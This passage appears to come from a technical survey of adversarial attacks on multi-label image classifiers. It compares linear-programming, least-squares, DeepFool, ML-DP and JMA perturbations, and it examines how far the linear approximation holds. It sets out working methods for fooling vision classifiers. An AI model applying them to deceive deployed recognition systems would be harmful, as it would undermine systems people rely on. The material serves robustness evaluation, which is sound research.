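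The combined direction w also connects linear programming with gradient attacks. The smallest perturbation satisfies w · r = t, which is only possible if every pixel value with a non-zero entry in w changes by the full amount t, in the direction of that entry's sign. In the example, w is (−4/7, 0, 3/7, 0), so the first value falls by t and the third rises by t. The other two entries are zero, so those pixel values can change by the intermediate amounts that balance the three constraints.

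Linear programming also takes a sign step, except at a few pixel values. Like a loss function, it combines the labels' gradients into a weighted sum. A loss function sets the weights from the current scores alone, whereas the linear programme sets them according to how each pixel value affects all the constrained labels.

### Why nearly every pixel value changes by the full amount

Very few pixel values can be intermediate. If the programme has a solution, at least one optimal solution lies at a corner, or vertex, of the permitted region, as in the earlier triangle. With n pixel values, the problem has n + 1 variables, including t, so a vertex is a point where at least n + 1 independent constraints hold exactly.

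Suppose there are k label constraints and no pixel value is at a limit of 0 or 1. At most k of the n + 1 exact constraints can then come from the labels, so at least n + 1 − k must have the form rⱼ = t or rⱼ = −t. When t is above zero, rⱼ can't equal both t and −t, so each of these constraints applies to a different pixel value. At least n + 1 − k pixel values therefore change by the full amount t, and at most k − 1 change by less.

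The four-pixel solutions match this count. With two label constraints, only the second pixel value changes by less than t. With three, the second and fourth do. The solution for the person alone leaves the fourth value unchanged, which is consistent with the count because this solution is not a vertex. The fourth value has no effect on the person's logit, so any change between −0.25 and 0.25 is equally good, and 0 lies between two optimal vertices.

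A pixel value can also change by less than t if it reaches its limit. In the version where the first pixel value started at 0.3, that value stops at its limit, so only the third value changes by the full t. Real photographs often contain pure black or pure white areas, where pixel values are already at a limit. A value of 0, for example, stays at 0 even if lowering it would help the attack.

For an image with 602,112 pixel values and 80 label constraints, at most 79 values change by less than t if no pixel limit is active, and the remaining 602,033 or more change by exactly t, up or down. The perturbation therefore looks like faint noise of uniform strength, even in parts of the image that have almost no effect on the target labels. Its root mean square deviation is almost equal to t, the highest value possible. This happens because the objective counts only the largest change, so any pixel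 value that helps even slightly can change by t without making the objective worse.

The choice of algorithm can also affect the result. The simplex method moves from vertex to vertex, so it returns a solution of this kind. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the region and, if several solutions are equally good, may return one that lies between them and has more intermediate values. Many solvers can then convert that solution into a vertex.

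### The size of the problem

For a 448 by 448 colour image, the programme has 602,113 variables, one for each pixel value plus t. Keeping every change between −t and t takes 1,204,224 inequalities. With 80 labels, each either flipped or guarded, the label pattern adds 80 more inequalities.

Those 80 rows contain nearly all the data. Each has a coefficient for every pixel value, which makes 48,168,960 Jacobian entries in total. Stored as 64-bit numbers, they take up about 385 megabytes. There are many more inequalities for t, but each contains only two variables, so together they add just 2.4 million coefficients.

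This linear programme is large, but some other networks would require a much larger one. Balda and colleagues consider an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with colour images of 680 by 480 pixels. It has as many outputs as inputs, so its Jacobian has around 8 × 10¹¹ entries, too many to store in most cases. They avoid storing it by linearising a single loss, which needs only one gradient. Doing the same for a multi-label classifier would bring back the single-row constraint and its failures. The number of labels is usually modest, so keeping the separate rows is feasible.

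The programme is easier to handle if the evaluator fixes t in advance. The 1.2 million inequalities then become simple bounds on single variables, and only the 80 label rows remain. The solver only has to check whether any r satisfies both the bounds and the rows. Repeating this check with different values of t, each chosen to halve the range that contains the smallest feasible t, narrows that range by a factor of about 1,000 in ten rounds.

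The evaluator can instead solve the dual, which has only 80 multipliers. For given multipliers, w is the gradient of a weighted sum of logits, so one backward pass computes it without storing the Jacobian. The evaluator still has to recover r afterward, including its entries for the few pixel values where w is zero.

These figures are for a single solve. An attack that recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image and tries again needs another solve each time.

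### When no perturbation satisfies the constraints

Without the pixel limits, and with no upper limit on t, the programme is infeasible only if the label constraints contradict each other. They can't do so if the Jacobian rows are linearly independent, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. For any combination of logit changes, there is then a perturbation that produces it in the linearised problem, although that perturbation may be too large to be useful.

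Tondi and colleagues assume such independence for JMA. They found that the assumption always held when the attack needed few iterations but occasionally failed when it needed many, and JMA then couldn't find a perturbation. A linear programme only needs the inequalities to be compatible, so the rows can depend on each other.

Adding a fourth label can make the constraints in the four-pixel example contradictory. Suppose "puppy" has the same Jacobian row as "dog" and a logit of −0.7, and the attacker wants to turn "puppy" on while keeping "dog" off. Then r₃ + 2r₄ must be at least 0.7 and at most 0.5. No perturbation can satisfy both constraints, because adding them cancels every pixel value and leaves 0 ≥ 0.2.

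In practice, limits on the pixel values and on t can also make the linear program infeasible. If the first three pixel values were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the attack could lower the first two by only 0.1 each and raise the third by only 0.1. This would reduce the person's logit by at most 0.8, but it has to fall by 2.

An evaluator may also cap t to keep the perturbation faint. For a single constraint, Balda and colleagues give the exact point at which this makes the problem impossible: the cap times ‖g‖₁ has to be at least as large as the required fall. With several constraints, the multipliers play the same role. In the four-pixel example, the weights of 1/7 combine the constraints into

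−(4/7)r₁ + (3/7)r₃ ≥ 5/14.

If no pixel value may change by more than 0.3, the left side can't exceed 0.3, which is less than 5/14. So no perturbation within this limit can produce the pattern in the linearised problem.

A solver reports such a case as "infeasible" and returns no usable perturbation. Many solvers also return a certificate of infeasibility, which is a set of multipliers that combine the constraints into an impossible inequality, like the two above. Labels with non-zero multipliers are involved in the conflict, so the evaluator can use the certificate to identify which requirements to reconsider. The certificate applies only to the linearised problem at the current image, so a perturbation that produces the pattern on the real network may still exist.

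Evaluators should record infeasibility separately from other failures, because a solver that runs out of time or into numerical difficulties hasn't shown that the pattern is impossible. Solvers also accept constraint violations within a small tolerance, often around a millionth. A margin well above the tolerance prevents such a violation from leaving a label on the wrong side of the threshold.

Balda and colleagues deal with infeasibility by enforcing only one of the two requirements. The evaluator can either drop the cap and minimise the size of the perturbation, or keep the cap and come as close as possible to satisfying the label constraint. With several labels, the second option needs an extra variable for each label constraint to measure its shortfall, and the programme minimises the sum of these shortfalls.

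With a cap of 0.3, the smallest total shortfall in the four-pixel example is 0.4. The perturbation (−0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3) puts the whole shortfall on the dog, whose logit rises by 0.9 instead of the permitted 0.5. If the fourth pixel value rises by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the dog's constraint holds, but the car stays off and has the whole shortfall. The two perturbations have the same total shortfall, so the solver may return either. An evaluator who cares more about one label has to give that label's shortfall a larger weight.

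## Solving the same constraints by least squares

An evaluator can keep every label constraint of the linear programme and change only the measure of size. With the Euclidean norm in place of the maximum norm that Zhou and colleagues chose, the problem becomes

minimise ½‖r‖₂²
subject to aᵢ · r ≥ bᵢ for every label i in A or B.

Squaring and halving the norm simplify the algebra without changing which r is smallest. The objective is now a sum of squares, so this is a least-squares problem with inequality constraints, also called a quadratic programme.

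### DeepFool and the single boundary

With one constraint, g · r ≤ −b, the perturbations that just satisfy it form a flat surface in pixel space. The shortest route to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, which here means along g:

r = −(b/‖g‖₂²) g.

In the four-pixel example, the gradient for "person" is (4, 2, −2, 0) and its logit has to fall by 2. The squares of the gradient's entries add up to 24, so r is (−0.33, −0.17, 0.17, 0). The first pixel value has twice the influence of the second and changes twice as much. The linear programme changed each of the first three values by 0.25.

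*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this projection to attack single-label classifiers. With two classes, it linearises the classifier's output at the current image, projects the image onto the linearised boundary, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. This amounts to Newton's method for one equation in many unknowns. With more than two classes, DeepFool linearises the boundary between the current class and each of the others, then projects onto the nearest of these linearised boundaries.

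On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about a fifth as large as those of the fast gradient sign method and slightly smaller than those of Szegedy and colleagues' weighted-sum method. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on that network, while the weighted-sum method took more than 50. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a version for the maximum norm, which is the sign step from the previous section.

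DeepFool doesn't extend directly to multi-label classifiers. After linearisation, the images that an ordinary classifier assigns to one class lie in a region with flat sides, and DeepFool only has to move an image across the nearest side to change its class. A multi-label attack with a target pattern of labels has to move the image into such a region, which means putting it on the right side of every boundary at once.

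DeepFool's method of getting past the boundary doesn't carry over either. Its steps often end exactly on the boundary, so it multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which can push a guarded label across its own boundary. If the dog's logit starts at −0.5 and the attack raises it to 0, multiplying r by 1.02 raises the predicted logit to 0.01, and the dog label appears. A margin on each constraint avoids this because it pushes every label towards its correct side.

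### ML-DP and the pseudo-inverse

Song and colleagues extended DeepFool to several labels in ML-DP. To describe it in the notation used here, stack the directions aᵢ as the rows of a matrix Q and the required changes bᵢ in a list b. Each round of the attack then has four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's output and the gradients for all labels in A and B at the current image, and fill in Q and b.
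2. Compute the step Δr = Qᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹b.
3. Add Δr to the image and run the network on the result.
4. Keep the result as the best so far if it satisfies more constraints than the previous best, or equally many with less distortion.

The matrix Qᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹ is a pseudo-inverse of Q, used in place of an inverse because Q isn't square. Song and colleagues warn that the procedure may not reach the smallest perturbation and may not converge, so they cap the number of rounds.

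The update line in the published pseudocode for ML-DP needs correcting before reimplementation. It adds the accumulated perturbation to the image in every round instead of only the new step. On an exactly linear network, the printed version would leave the image unchanged in the first round, reach the thresholds in the second, and have moved the image three times the required distance by the end of the third.

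The second step has a more serious problem. The constraints say aᵢ · r ≥ bᵢ, but the pseudo-inverse finds the smallest solution of aᵢ · r = bᵢ. Song and colleagues write down the inequalities and then describe their method as solving a set of linear equations. For a flip, the difference is usually harmless, since the smallest perturbation tends to stop at the threshold anyway. For a guarded label, bᵢ is how far the label's score can move before it crosses the threshold, and the equation forces the score to move that whole distance, so a label that the classifier confidently and correctly reports as absent is pushed up to its threshold.

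The four-pixel example shows the cost. Suppose the dog's logit is −4 instead of −0.5, so that the guard has plenty of room. The linear programme can then ignore the dog, and its solution is (−0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3), with a largest change of 0.30. The pseudo-inverse requires the person's logit to fall by 2, the car's to rise by 1 and the dog's to rise by 4. Its solution is about

r = (0.27, −1.52, 0.03, 1.98).

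The largest change is 1.98, more than six times the largest change in the linear programme's solution, and pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Clipping the result to that range leaves the person's logit at 2.03 and the car's at −0.94, and neither label flips.

The choice of norm explains little of this, since a linear programme forced to put the dog label exactly on its threshold would still need a largest change of 1.75. Repeating the step doesn't help either, because it is zero once every label is on its threshold.

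These figures use logits. ML-DP uses scores instead, which makes the drag worse. The sigmoid is almost flat at a logit of −4, so the linearised score requires the dog's logit to rise by 27.3 instead of 4, and the largest pixel change becomes 14.6.

In a test that flips one present and one absent label out of 20, 18 of the 20 equations belong to labels the attack doesn't need to change. Liu and colleagues observe that ML-DP doesn't solve its stated problem directly and may produce large perturbations as a result. The equations are probably a bigger cause of ML-DP's large perturbations than the number of constraints, which Song and colleagues give as the cause.

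An evaluator can repair the method by leaving out the guarded labels at first, solving for the flips, and then adding back any guard that the solution violates. With the dog's logit at −4, solving for the flips alone gives r = (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.17). This raises the dog's logit by 0.67, which is too little to change the label, so the solution needs no guard. If the logit started at −0.5, the same perturbation would add the dog to the predicted labels, and the evaluator would have to restore the guard. With many labels, adding one guard can make another unnecessary, so the evaluator needs a systematic way to decide which constraints to enforce.

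### JMA: choosing where the logits should land

JMA, the attack by Tondi and colleagues, determines this as part of the solution. Its derivation starts from d = Jr, the list of predicted logit changes, one per label. Many perturbations r produce the same d, so the first step is to find the shortest.

Any perturbation splits into a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, Jᵀμ, and a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder changes no logit in the linear approximation and only adds length, so the shortest perturbation has none. Substituting r = Jᵀμ into Jr = d gives JJᵀμ = d, and therefore

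r = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

Tondi and colleagues mistakenly treat the matrix JᵀJ as positive definite in their proof, which it cannot be when there are more pixel values than labels. The formula is still correct, by the argument above.

ML-DP uses the same formula with d fixed in advance, so that every label lands on its threshold. JMA leaves d open and asks what each choice would cost. The squared length of the shortest perturbation is

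‖r‖₂² = dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

Its square root is a Mahalanobis distance, a measure used in statistics that counts some directions as longer than others. The matrix JJᵀ determines how much each direction counts. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the labels' gradients, and a label with a longer gradient takes a smaller perturbation to move. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two labels' gradients overlap.

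For the car and the dog alone, JJᵀ has 12 and 5 on the diagonal and 6 elsewhere. The positive 6 means the two logits tend to rise together. The smallest perturbation that raises the car's logit by 1 and the dog's by 0.5 has a squared length of 0.083. Raising the car's by 1 while lowering the dog's by 0.5 requires a squared length of 0.583, seven times as much, although each logit moves just as far.

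The next task is to find the cheapest d that produces the target pattern:

minimise dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d
subject to sᵢdᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every label i.

The smallest d often does not give the smallest perturbation. With the dog's logit at −4, the smallest acceptable logit changes are −2 for the person, 1 for the car and 0 for the dog, which require a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.70. Allowing the dog's logit to rise by 0.67 reduces the norm to 0.50. Moving the dog's logit to its threshold, as ML-DP does, requires a norm of 2.51.

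Holding guarded labels still is close to the approach in *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*. That attack sums the guarded labels' losses and removes from its step any component along the gradient of the sum, so the sum stays constant to first order. It does not pull any label towards its threshold. With a single guarded label, this rules out even harmless drift. With several, one label's loss can rise while another's falls, so harmful drift is still possible.

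### Non-negative least squares

A solver can find the cheapest d through the dual problem. As in the linear programme's dual, non-negative multipliers λᵢ combine the constraints into w · r ≥ Σλᵢbᵢ, where w = Σλᵢaᵢ. The square ‖r − w‖₂² can't be negative, so ½‖r‖₂² is at least w · r − ½‖w‖₂². Together these give

½‖r‖₂² ≥ Σλᵢbᵢ − ½‖w‖₂².

The dual problem is to choose multipliers that maximize the right-hand side. At the maximum the two sides are equal, which requires r = w. The multipliers therefore give the perturbation as a weighted sum of the labels' gradients. A guard with slack has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the sum.

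Because the multipliers can't be negative and the objective is quadratic, this is a non-negative least-squares problem. Tondi and colleagues' solver computes the best value for one multiplier with the others fixed, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and moves on to the next.

With the dog at −4 and all multipliers starting at zero, the person's multiplier becomes 2/24 and the car's 1/12. The dog's best value is negative, so its multiplier stays at zero, and one pass gives the exact answer. With the dog at −0.5, all three constraints matter, and the multipliers approach 1/11, 17/132 and 1/11. After ten passes, the dog's multiplier is within about 1% of its final value. The perturbation is then about (−0.364, 0.076, 0.348, 0.076), which is very close to the linear programme's solution because three exact constraints on four pixel values leave little freedom.

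JMA's general form compares the target pattern with every alternative, so 20 labels would need 1,048,575 constraints and as many multipliers. When every combination of labels is possible, one inequality per label is enough, because the inequality for a pattern that differs from the target in five labels, for example, is the sum of those five labels' inequalities.

For 80 labels, the evaluator computes the Jacobian once and reduces it to the 80 by 80 matrix JJᵀ, so the solver works with 6,400 numbers instead of 48 million coefficients. Including the pixel limits would make the problem larger, because each limit that affects the solution needs its own multiplier, so JMA leaves them out and clips the result instead.

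Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, had already derived a dual of this kind for a set of separate linear classifiers, some to be attacked and some protected. They were motivated by the side effects of ordinary attacks. In one of their tests, an attack on a gender classifier cut the accuracy of a glasses classifier from 98.69% to 88.42%. For neural networks, however, they combined the gradients with weights chosen in advance, whereas JMA calculates the weights from each Jacobian.

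*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) uses another quadratic programme, which avoids linearising the constraints. It attacks ordinary classifiers and tries to make up to 20 chosen classes the top predictions in a chosen order. A typical network ends in a linear layer that turns a list of internal features into logits, so conditions on the logits are exactly linear in those features. QuadAttacK solves for the smallest change to the features that satisfies them, then uses backpropagation to find pixel changes that produce it.

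Paniagua and colleagues argue that distances between features reflect the content of images better than distances between pixels do. The drawback, as JMA's derivation shows, is that a small change in the features may require a large change to the image. Their method includes the pixel norm only in the second stage, after the programme has determined the target features.

### What each norm does to an image

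The linear programme and the least-squares problem both combine the labels' gradients into a weighted sum w, though with different weights. The linear programme changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, and the sign of the matching entry in w determines the direction. Least squares changes each pixel value in proportion to its entry in w.

The same contrast appears in signal processing. In *Democratic Representations*, Studer, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) proved that when a system has M independent equations in N unknowns, with M smaller than N, some solution with the smallest maximum norm has at least N − M + 1 entries whose magnitude equals that maximum. This is the same count as for the linear programme. They call such solutions democratic because every entry carries about the same weight. In their example, the entries of the least-squares solution varied much more, and minimising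 the sum of absolute values left most entries at or near zero.

That last measure also leads to a linear programme, as Belavadi and colleagues show. For the four-pixel example with the dog at −4, the three choices give:

| Quantity minimised | r | Largest change | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | (−0.3, −0.1, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Euclidean norm | (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.17) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
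| Sum of absolute changes | (−0.25, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.56 |

On a real image, the gap between the first two can be much wider. Suppose that 1% of the 602,112 pixel values have a derivative of 0.01 for some label, the rest have a derivative of 0.0001, and the label's logit has to fall by 4.6. The linear programme changes every value by 0.038, or about ten brightness steps. Least squares changes the influential 1% by 0.076, or about 19 steps, and the rest by 0.0008, or a fifth of a step. The largest change from least squares is twice that from the linear programme, but the Euclidean norm of its perturbation is 5.9 instead of 29.8.

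Saving the least-squares image as an ordinary file would round away the smaller changes. In this example they contribute only about 1% of the fall in the logit, so losing them has little effect, but an evaluator should still run the network on the saved file. If all the derivatives had the same absolute value, the two perturbations would be identical.

The maximum norm suits a test with a stated limit per pixel value, such as a claim that a classifier withstands any change of up to eight brightness steps. An evaluator checking that claim would learn little from a perturbation that has a small Euclidean norm but exceeds the limit in a few places. The Euclidean norm is better when the total amount of distortion matters, or when the evaluator wants to see which parts of the image the classifier relies on for the attacked labels. It also requires a smaller calculation. Neither norm guarantees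 the less noticeable image, because a faint change everywhere may be visible as grain in a clear sky, and a concentrated one may be visible as a patch.

Whichever norm the evaluator picks, comparing two attacks by only one of them favours the attack that minimises it. A fair comparison reports both.

### Dependent and nearly dependent labels

Unlike the linear programme, the formula r = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d requires the rows of the Jacobian J to be linearly independent (full rank), because otherwise JJᵀ has no inverse. ML-DP likewise requires the rows for the labels in A and B to be linearly independent.

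Suppose the attacker in the four-pixel example wants to keep both "dog" and its duplicate "puppy" absent. The inequalities require r₃ + 2r₄ to be at most 0.5 and at most 0.7, so the second is redundant. ML-DP's equations require the same sum to equal both 0.5 and 0.7, which is impossible.

Rows that are almost dependent also cause trouble. If the row for "puppy" is (0, 0, 1, 2.1), an inverse exists, but the only solution of the four equations is (−3.25, 2, −3.5, 2), whose largest change is 3.5. The linear programme's original solution already satisfies the extra guard, with a largest change of 0.357. Classifiers with related labels, such as "bicycle" and "wheeled vehicle", may well produce nearly dependent rows.

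JMA failed in practice when the rows became dependent, but neither its dual problem nor its final formula, r = Σλᵢaᵢ, contains an inverse. In principle, a solver could therefore handle dependent rows as long as the inequalities are compatible, as they are for the dog and the puppy. If JMA fails on a rank-deficient Jacobian, an evaluator should check whether the target pattern is contradictory, for instance by giving the same constraints to a linear programming solver.

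## How small a perturbation must be for its effect to stay linear

The linear programme and the least-squares methods both rely on Jr to predict the change in the logits, and this prediction becomes less accurate as the perturbation r grows.

### The error bound

For a logit with continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

zᵢ(x + r) = zᵢ(x) + Jᵢr + ½rᵀHr,

where H is the table of the logit's second derivatives at some point on the line between x and x + r. The last term is the error of the linear approximation. If the curvature along that line is at most M in every direction, the error is at most M‖r‖₂²/2.

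In the toy network z = 4x₁² − 2x₂ + 0.4, the only non-zero second derivative is 8, so M is 8 and the error is at most 4‖r‖₂². Changing both pixel values by 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0008 and an actual error of 0.0004. Changing both by 0.1 gives a bound of 0.08 and an actual error of 0.04. The predicted change grows tenfold and the error a hundredfold, so the error rises from under 1% of the prediction to nearly 7%. An attack can therefore reduce the error by taking several short steps and computing a new Jacobian for each.

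The bound depends on the Euclidean norm even when the attack minimises the maximum norm. In the earlier example where 1% of the pixel values had most of the influence, the linear programme's perturbation had a Euclidean norm of 29.8, and the least-squares perturbation had a norm of 5.9. The linear programme's worst-case error is therefore about 25 times as large. The actual errors may differ by less, because they depend on the curvature in the direction of each perturbation.

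An evaluator rarely knows M for a deep network, and a network built from ReLUs has no such M, because its gradient changes abruptly where a unit switches on or off. In either case, the actual change in a logit is the average of Jᵢr along the line from x to x + r, with the Jacobian recomputed at each point. The linear approximation uses only the value of Jᵢr at x.

### Activation regions

A ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant, as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. The images that leave every unit in the same state form an activation region, and within that region the Jacobian gives the exact change in the logits.

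Consider a network with one hidden unit, h = max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 9.8), and the logit z = 4h + 0.1. At x = (0.5, 0.5), h is 0.2 and z is 0.9, so the label is present. The Jacobian row is (40, 40), and the linear programme lowers both pixel values by 0.9/80, or 0.01125, to bring the logit to 0. But the unit switches off once both values have fallen by 0.01, and the logit stops at 0.1. The linearised problem has a solution, but no change to these two values can remove the label, because the logit never falls below 0.1.

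A perturbation that is tiny at each pixel can still switch many units, because each unit adds up changes from many pixel values. If a unit's input is p and its weights on the pixels are w, a perturbation with maximum norm t can switch it once t exceeds |p|/‖w‖₁. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, for a total of 802,816 units. If the values of t needed to switch them were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the most sensitive unit would switch at about 0.0000006. A change of one brightness step (1/255) would be enough to switch any one of about 6,300 units, though no single perturbation could switch them all.

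A logit stays continuous when a perturbation crosses a boundary between linear regions, and only its slope changes. Switching one unit among hundreds of thousands usually changes that slope very little. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Wu that found similar gradients in neighbouring regions. The linear approximation can therefore stay useful well beyond the region where it is exact.

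### A linear programme confined to one region

An attack can also stay inside the region. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) does this for single-label classifiers with a linear programme that uses the maximum norm. The method runs the network on the original image and records the state of every ReLU. For each inactive unit, the programme requires the unit's input to stay at or below zero and sets its output to zero. For each active unit, it requires the input to stay at or above zero and sets the output equal to the input. (The paper's printed formula swaps these two outputs.) The last constraints require the class that was originally second most likely to score highest.

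Any solution works on the real network, apart from rounding. A smaller perturbation may exist in another region, so the result is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial image. If the programme has no solution, this rules out adversarial images only in the region around the original image.

Every unit adds a constraint, so solving the full programme would be slow. Bastani and colleagues first solve it with only the equalities, then add the inequalities that the solution violates and solve again. This cut the time per image on LeNet, a small digit classifier, from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

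When each pixel value could change by at most 20 brightness steps, the linear programme found adversarial images for 7.15% of the test digits. Szegedy and colleagues' weighted-sum method found them for 1.32%, and the fast gradient sign method for one digit in 10,000. On a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the linear programme succeeded on 61.5% of the images, with an average change of 2.82 brightness steps.

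A single activation region can evidently contain useful perturbations, at least in these small networks. A multi-label version would replace the class comparison with one inequality per label. But in a network with millions of units, the region may be too small to contain an input that produces the target label pattern, and outside the region an evaluator has to rely on the linear approximation.

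### The linearity hypothesis and its critics

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. A sign step of size ε moves a linear output by ε‖g‖₁, which can grow with the number of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks behave the same way, since developers choose components such as ReLUs partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

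"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the success of the fast gradient sign method as its main evidence for linearity. With a step of 0.25 per pixel, the method made one digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of the test images. The paper also plotted one digit's ten logits against the step size, and the plots were straight lines with a few bends.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the output also grows with the number of inputs, so the relative effect of the perturbation stays the same. In the notation used here, the smallest change for one label is b/‖g‖₁, and extra pixels can raise b as well as ‖g‖₁. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each set. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with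 a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. It separated images whose right half was black from images whose right half was white. The left half of each image was random noise. Moving an image towards the boundary turned its right half grey, so a person would also have found the result ambiguous.

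Tanay and Griffin argue that a boundary can separate the training images well and still lie very close to them, because it tilts along directions in which the images hardly vary. Building on this, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

Tanay and Griffin argue convincingly that linearity alone doesn't explain adversarial vulnerability, since their linear classifiers differ so much in how vulnerable they are. This isn't an argument against linear programming attacks, which would be exact on any of those classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues' results don't establish whether such attacks are accurate on deep networks. Their perturbation of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, and its success shows that the gradient gave a useful direction, but not that it predicted the size of the change.

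The same caution applies to a finding by van Thiel, who attacked each label separately with a fixed limit. Absent labels were easier to switch on when their scores were closer to the threshold. The correlation was 0.72 to 0.76 for three of the four combinations of classifier and dataset, and the fourth showed none. He suggests this could be a sign of linearity, but a nonlinear network would show the same pattern if labels that start further from the threshold need a larger perturbation.

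### Recent measurements

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the range over which the linear approximation holds in seven trained networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They compared the actual change in each network's embedding, the list of features it computes before any final classification, with the change predicted by the Jacobian. They recorded the perturbation size at which the two first differed by more than 10%, in either squared length or direction. They expressed this size in grey levels, where one grey level is a root mean square change of one brightness step. A perturbation from the linear programme changes nearly every value by t, so one grey level corresponds to a t of about 1/255.

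For random directions, the median limit ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Both are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 was trained without labels. As a group, transformers had no higher limits than convolutional networks. The limit was 0.16 for ViT-S/16, another transformer, and 0.15 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Training seems to matter more than architecture, since the limit for ViT-S/16 was 6.9 grey levels before training.

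Attacks don't use random directions, and the linear approximation fails at smaller perturbations in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. Along the direction with the largest predicted effect, at least 90% of the images passed the 10% limit before the perturbation reached 0.1 grey levels. At about one grey level, the embedding moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance in every network.

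The linear approximation can also make the opposite error and miss a change. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested directions in which the Jacobian predicts no change in the embedding. With perturbations of around one grey level, trained networks' embeddings of most images changed as much as the Jacobian predicts for a typical random direction. A guarded label can therefore drift even when it looks safe in the linear programme.

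Two of their tests are closer to the attacks covered here, although they used single-label classifiers. Across four classifiers, the first step of DeepFool moved the score difference by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. DeepFool aims only 2% past the boundary, so even a small shortfall can stop the predicted class from changing, and the first step changed it for only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. The other test used ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. ODIN changes every pixel value by the same amount, according to the sign of the gradient, much as the linear programme does. At 0.357 grey levels, the Jacobian predicted the sign of the effect correctly in at least 97.8% of the images, but the median effect was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

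An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps, so if every value changes by less than half a step, rounding restores the original image exactly. The median limits for random directions are all below half a step, so for these networks, a uniform perturbation large enough to remain after saving will usually be too large for the first Jacobian to predict its effect within 10%.

Some developers train networks to be more linear. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a penalty that Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, ELLE uses two random points near an image and a third on the line between them. The penalty is based on the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value found by linear interpolation between the losses at the other two. This should make linear attacks more accurate, but Szymkowiak and colleagues didn't measure networks trained this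 way.

Training networks on adversarial examples had mixed results for the range in which a perturbation's effect stays linear. Training against perturbations with a limited Euclidean norm left ResNet-50's range at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels. Training against changes of up to four grey levels per pixel value raised ViT-S/16's range from 0.23 to 0.77, still far below the four levels used in training.

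### The ratio check

Since the range varies with the network, the image and the direction, an evaluator should measure it for the attack at hand. The check needs one extra run of the network. For each label, divide the actual change in the logit by the predicted change:

ρᵢ = (zᵢ(x + r) − zᵢ(x)) / Jᵢr.

This ratio is the average slope along the perturbation divided by the slope at the start, by the averaging formula above. In the toy network z = 4x₁² − 2x₂ + 0.4, the ratio is 0.993 when both values change by 0.01 and 0.933 when both change by 0.1.

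| Ratio | What happened to the logit | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | It moved about as far as predicted | Keep the step, and try a longer one |
| Between 0 and 1 | It moved the right way, but too little | Recompute the Jacobian and continue |
| Near 0 | It barely moved, or moved and came back | Shorten the step |
| Below 0 | It moved the wrong way | Reject the step and shorten it |
| Well above 1 | It moved further than predicted | Check the guarded labels |

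The check should use logits, because a saturated sigmoid would distort the ratio. It should also use the perturbation that the network received, after any clipping and rounding.

The margin determines how low the ratio can go before a flip fails. If the logit starts at z and the linear programme requires a margin m beyond the threshold, the flip succeeds when the ratio is above |z|/(|z| + m). With a margin of 1, the ratio must be above 0.82 for a label with a score of 0.99, but only above 0.29 for one with a score of 0.6. The same margin allows less error when the label's score starts further from the threshold.

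For guarded labels, the ratio of actual to predicted change can be misleading. If a label has a logit of −4, a predicted change of 0.001 and an actual change of 0.01 give a ratio of 10, but the label is still far from flipping. An actual change of 5 would flip it. Comparing the prediction error with the logit's distance from the threshold is more informative.

Repeating the check with shorter perturbations in the same direction helps find the cause of a bad ratio. On a smooth network, once the perturbation is short enough, halving it should roughly halve the ratio's distance from 1. If the ratio settles at a value other than 1, the Jacobian is probably wrong, perhaps because the code omits a preprocessing step or because the network's output varies randomly between runs. At extremely small sizes, rounding errors in the logits make the ratio meaningless. Some defences also distort gradients,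 so a bad ratio doesn't mean the classifier is robust.

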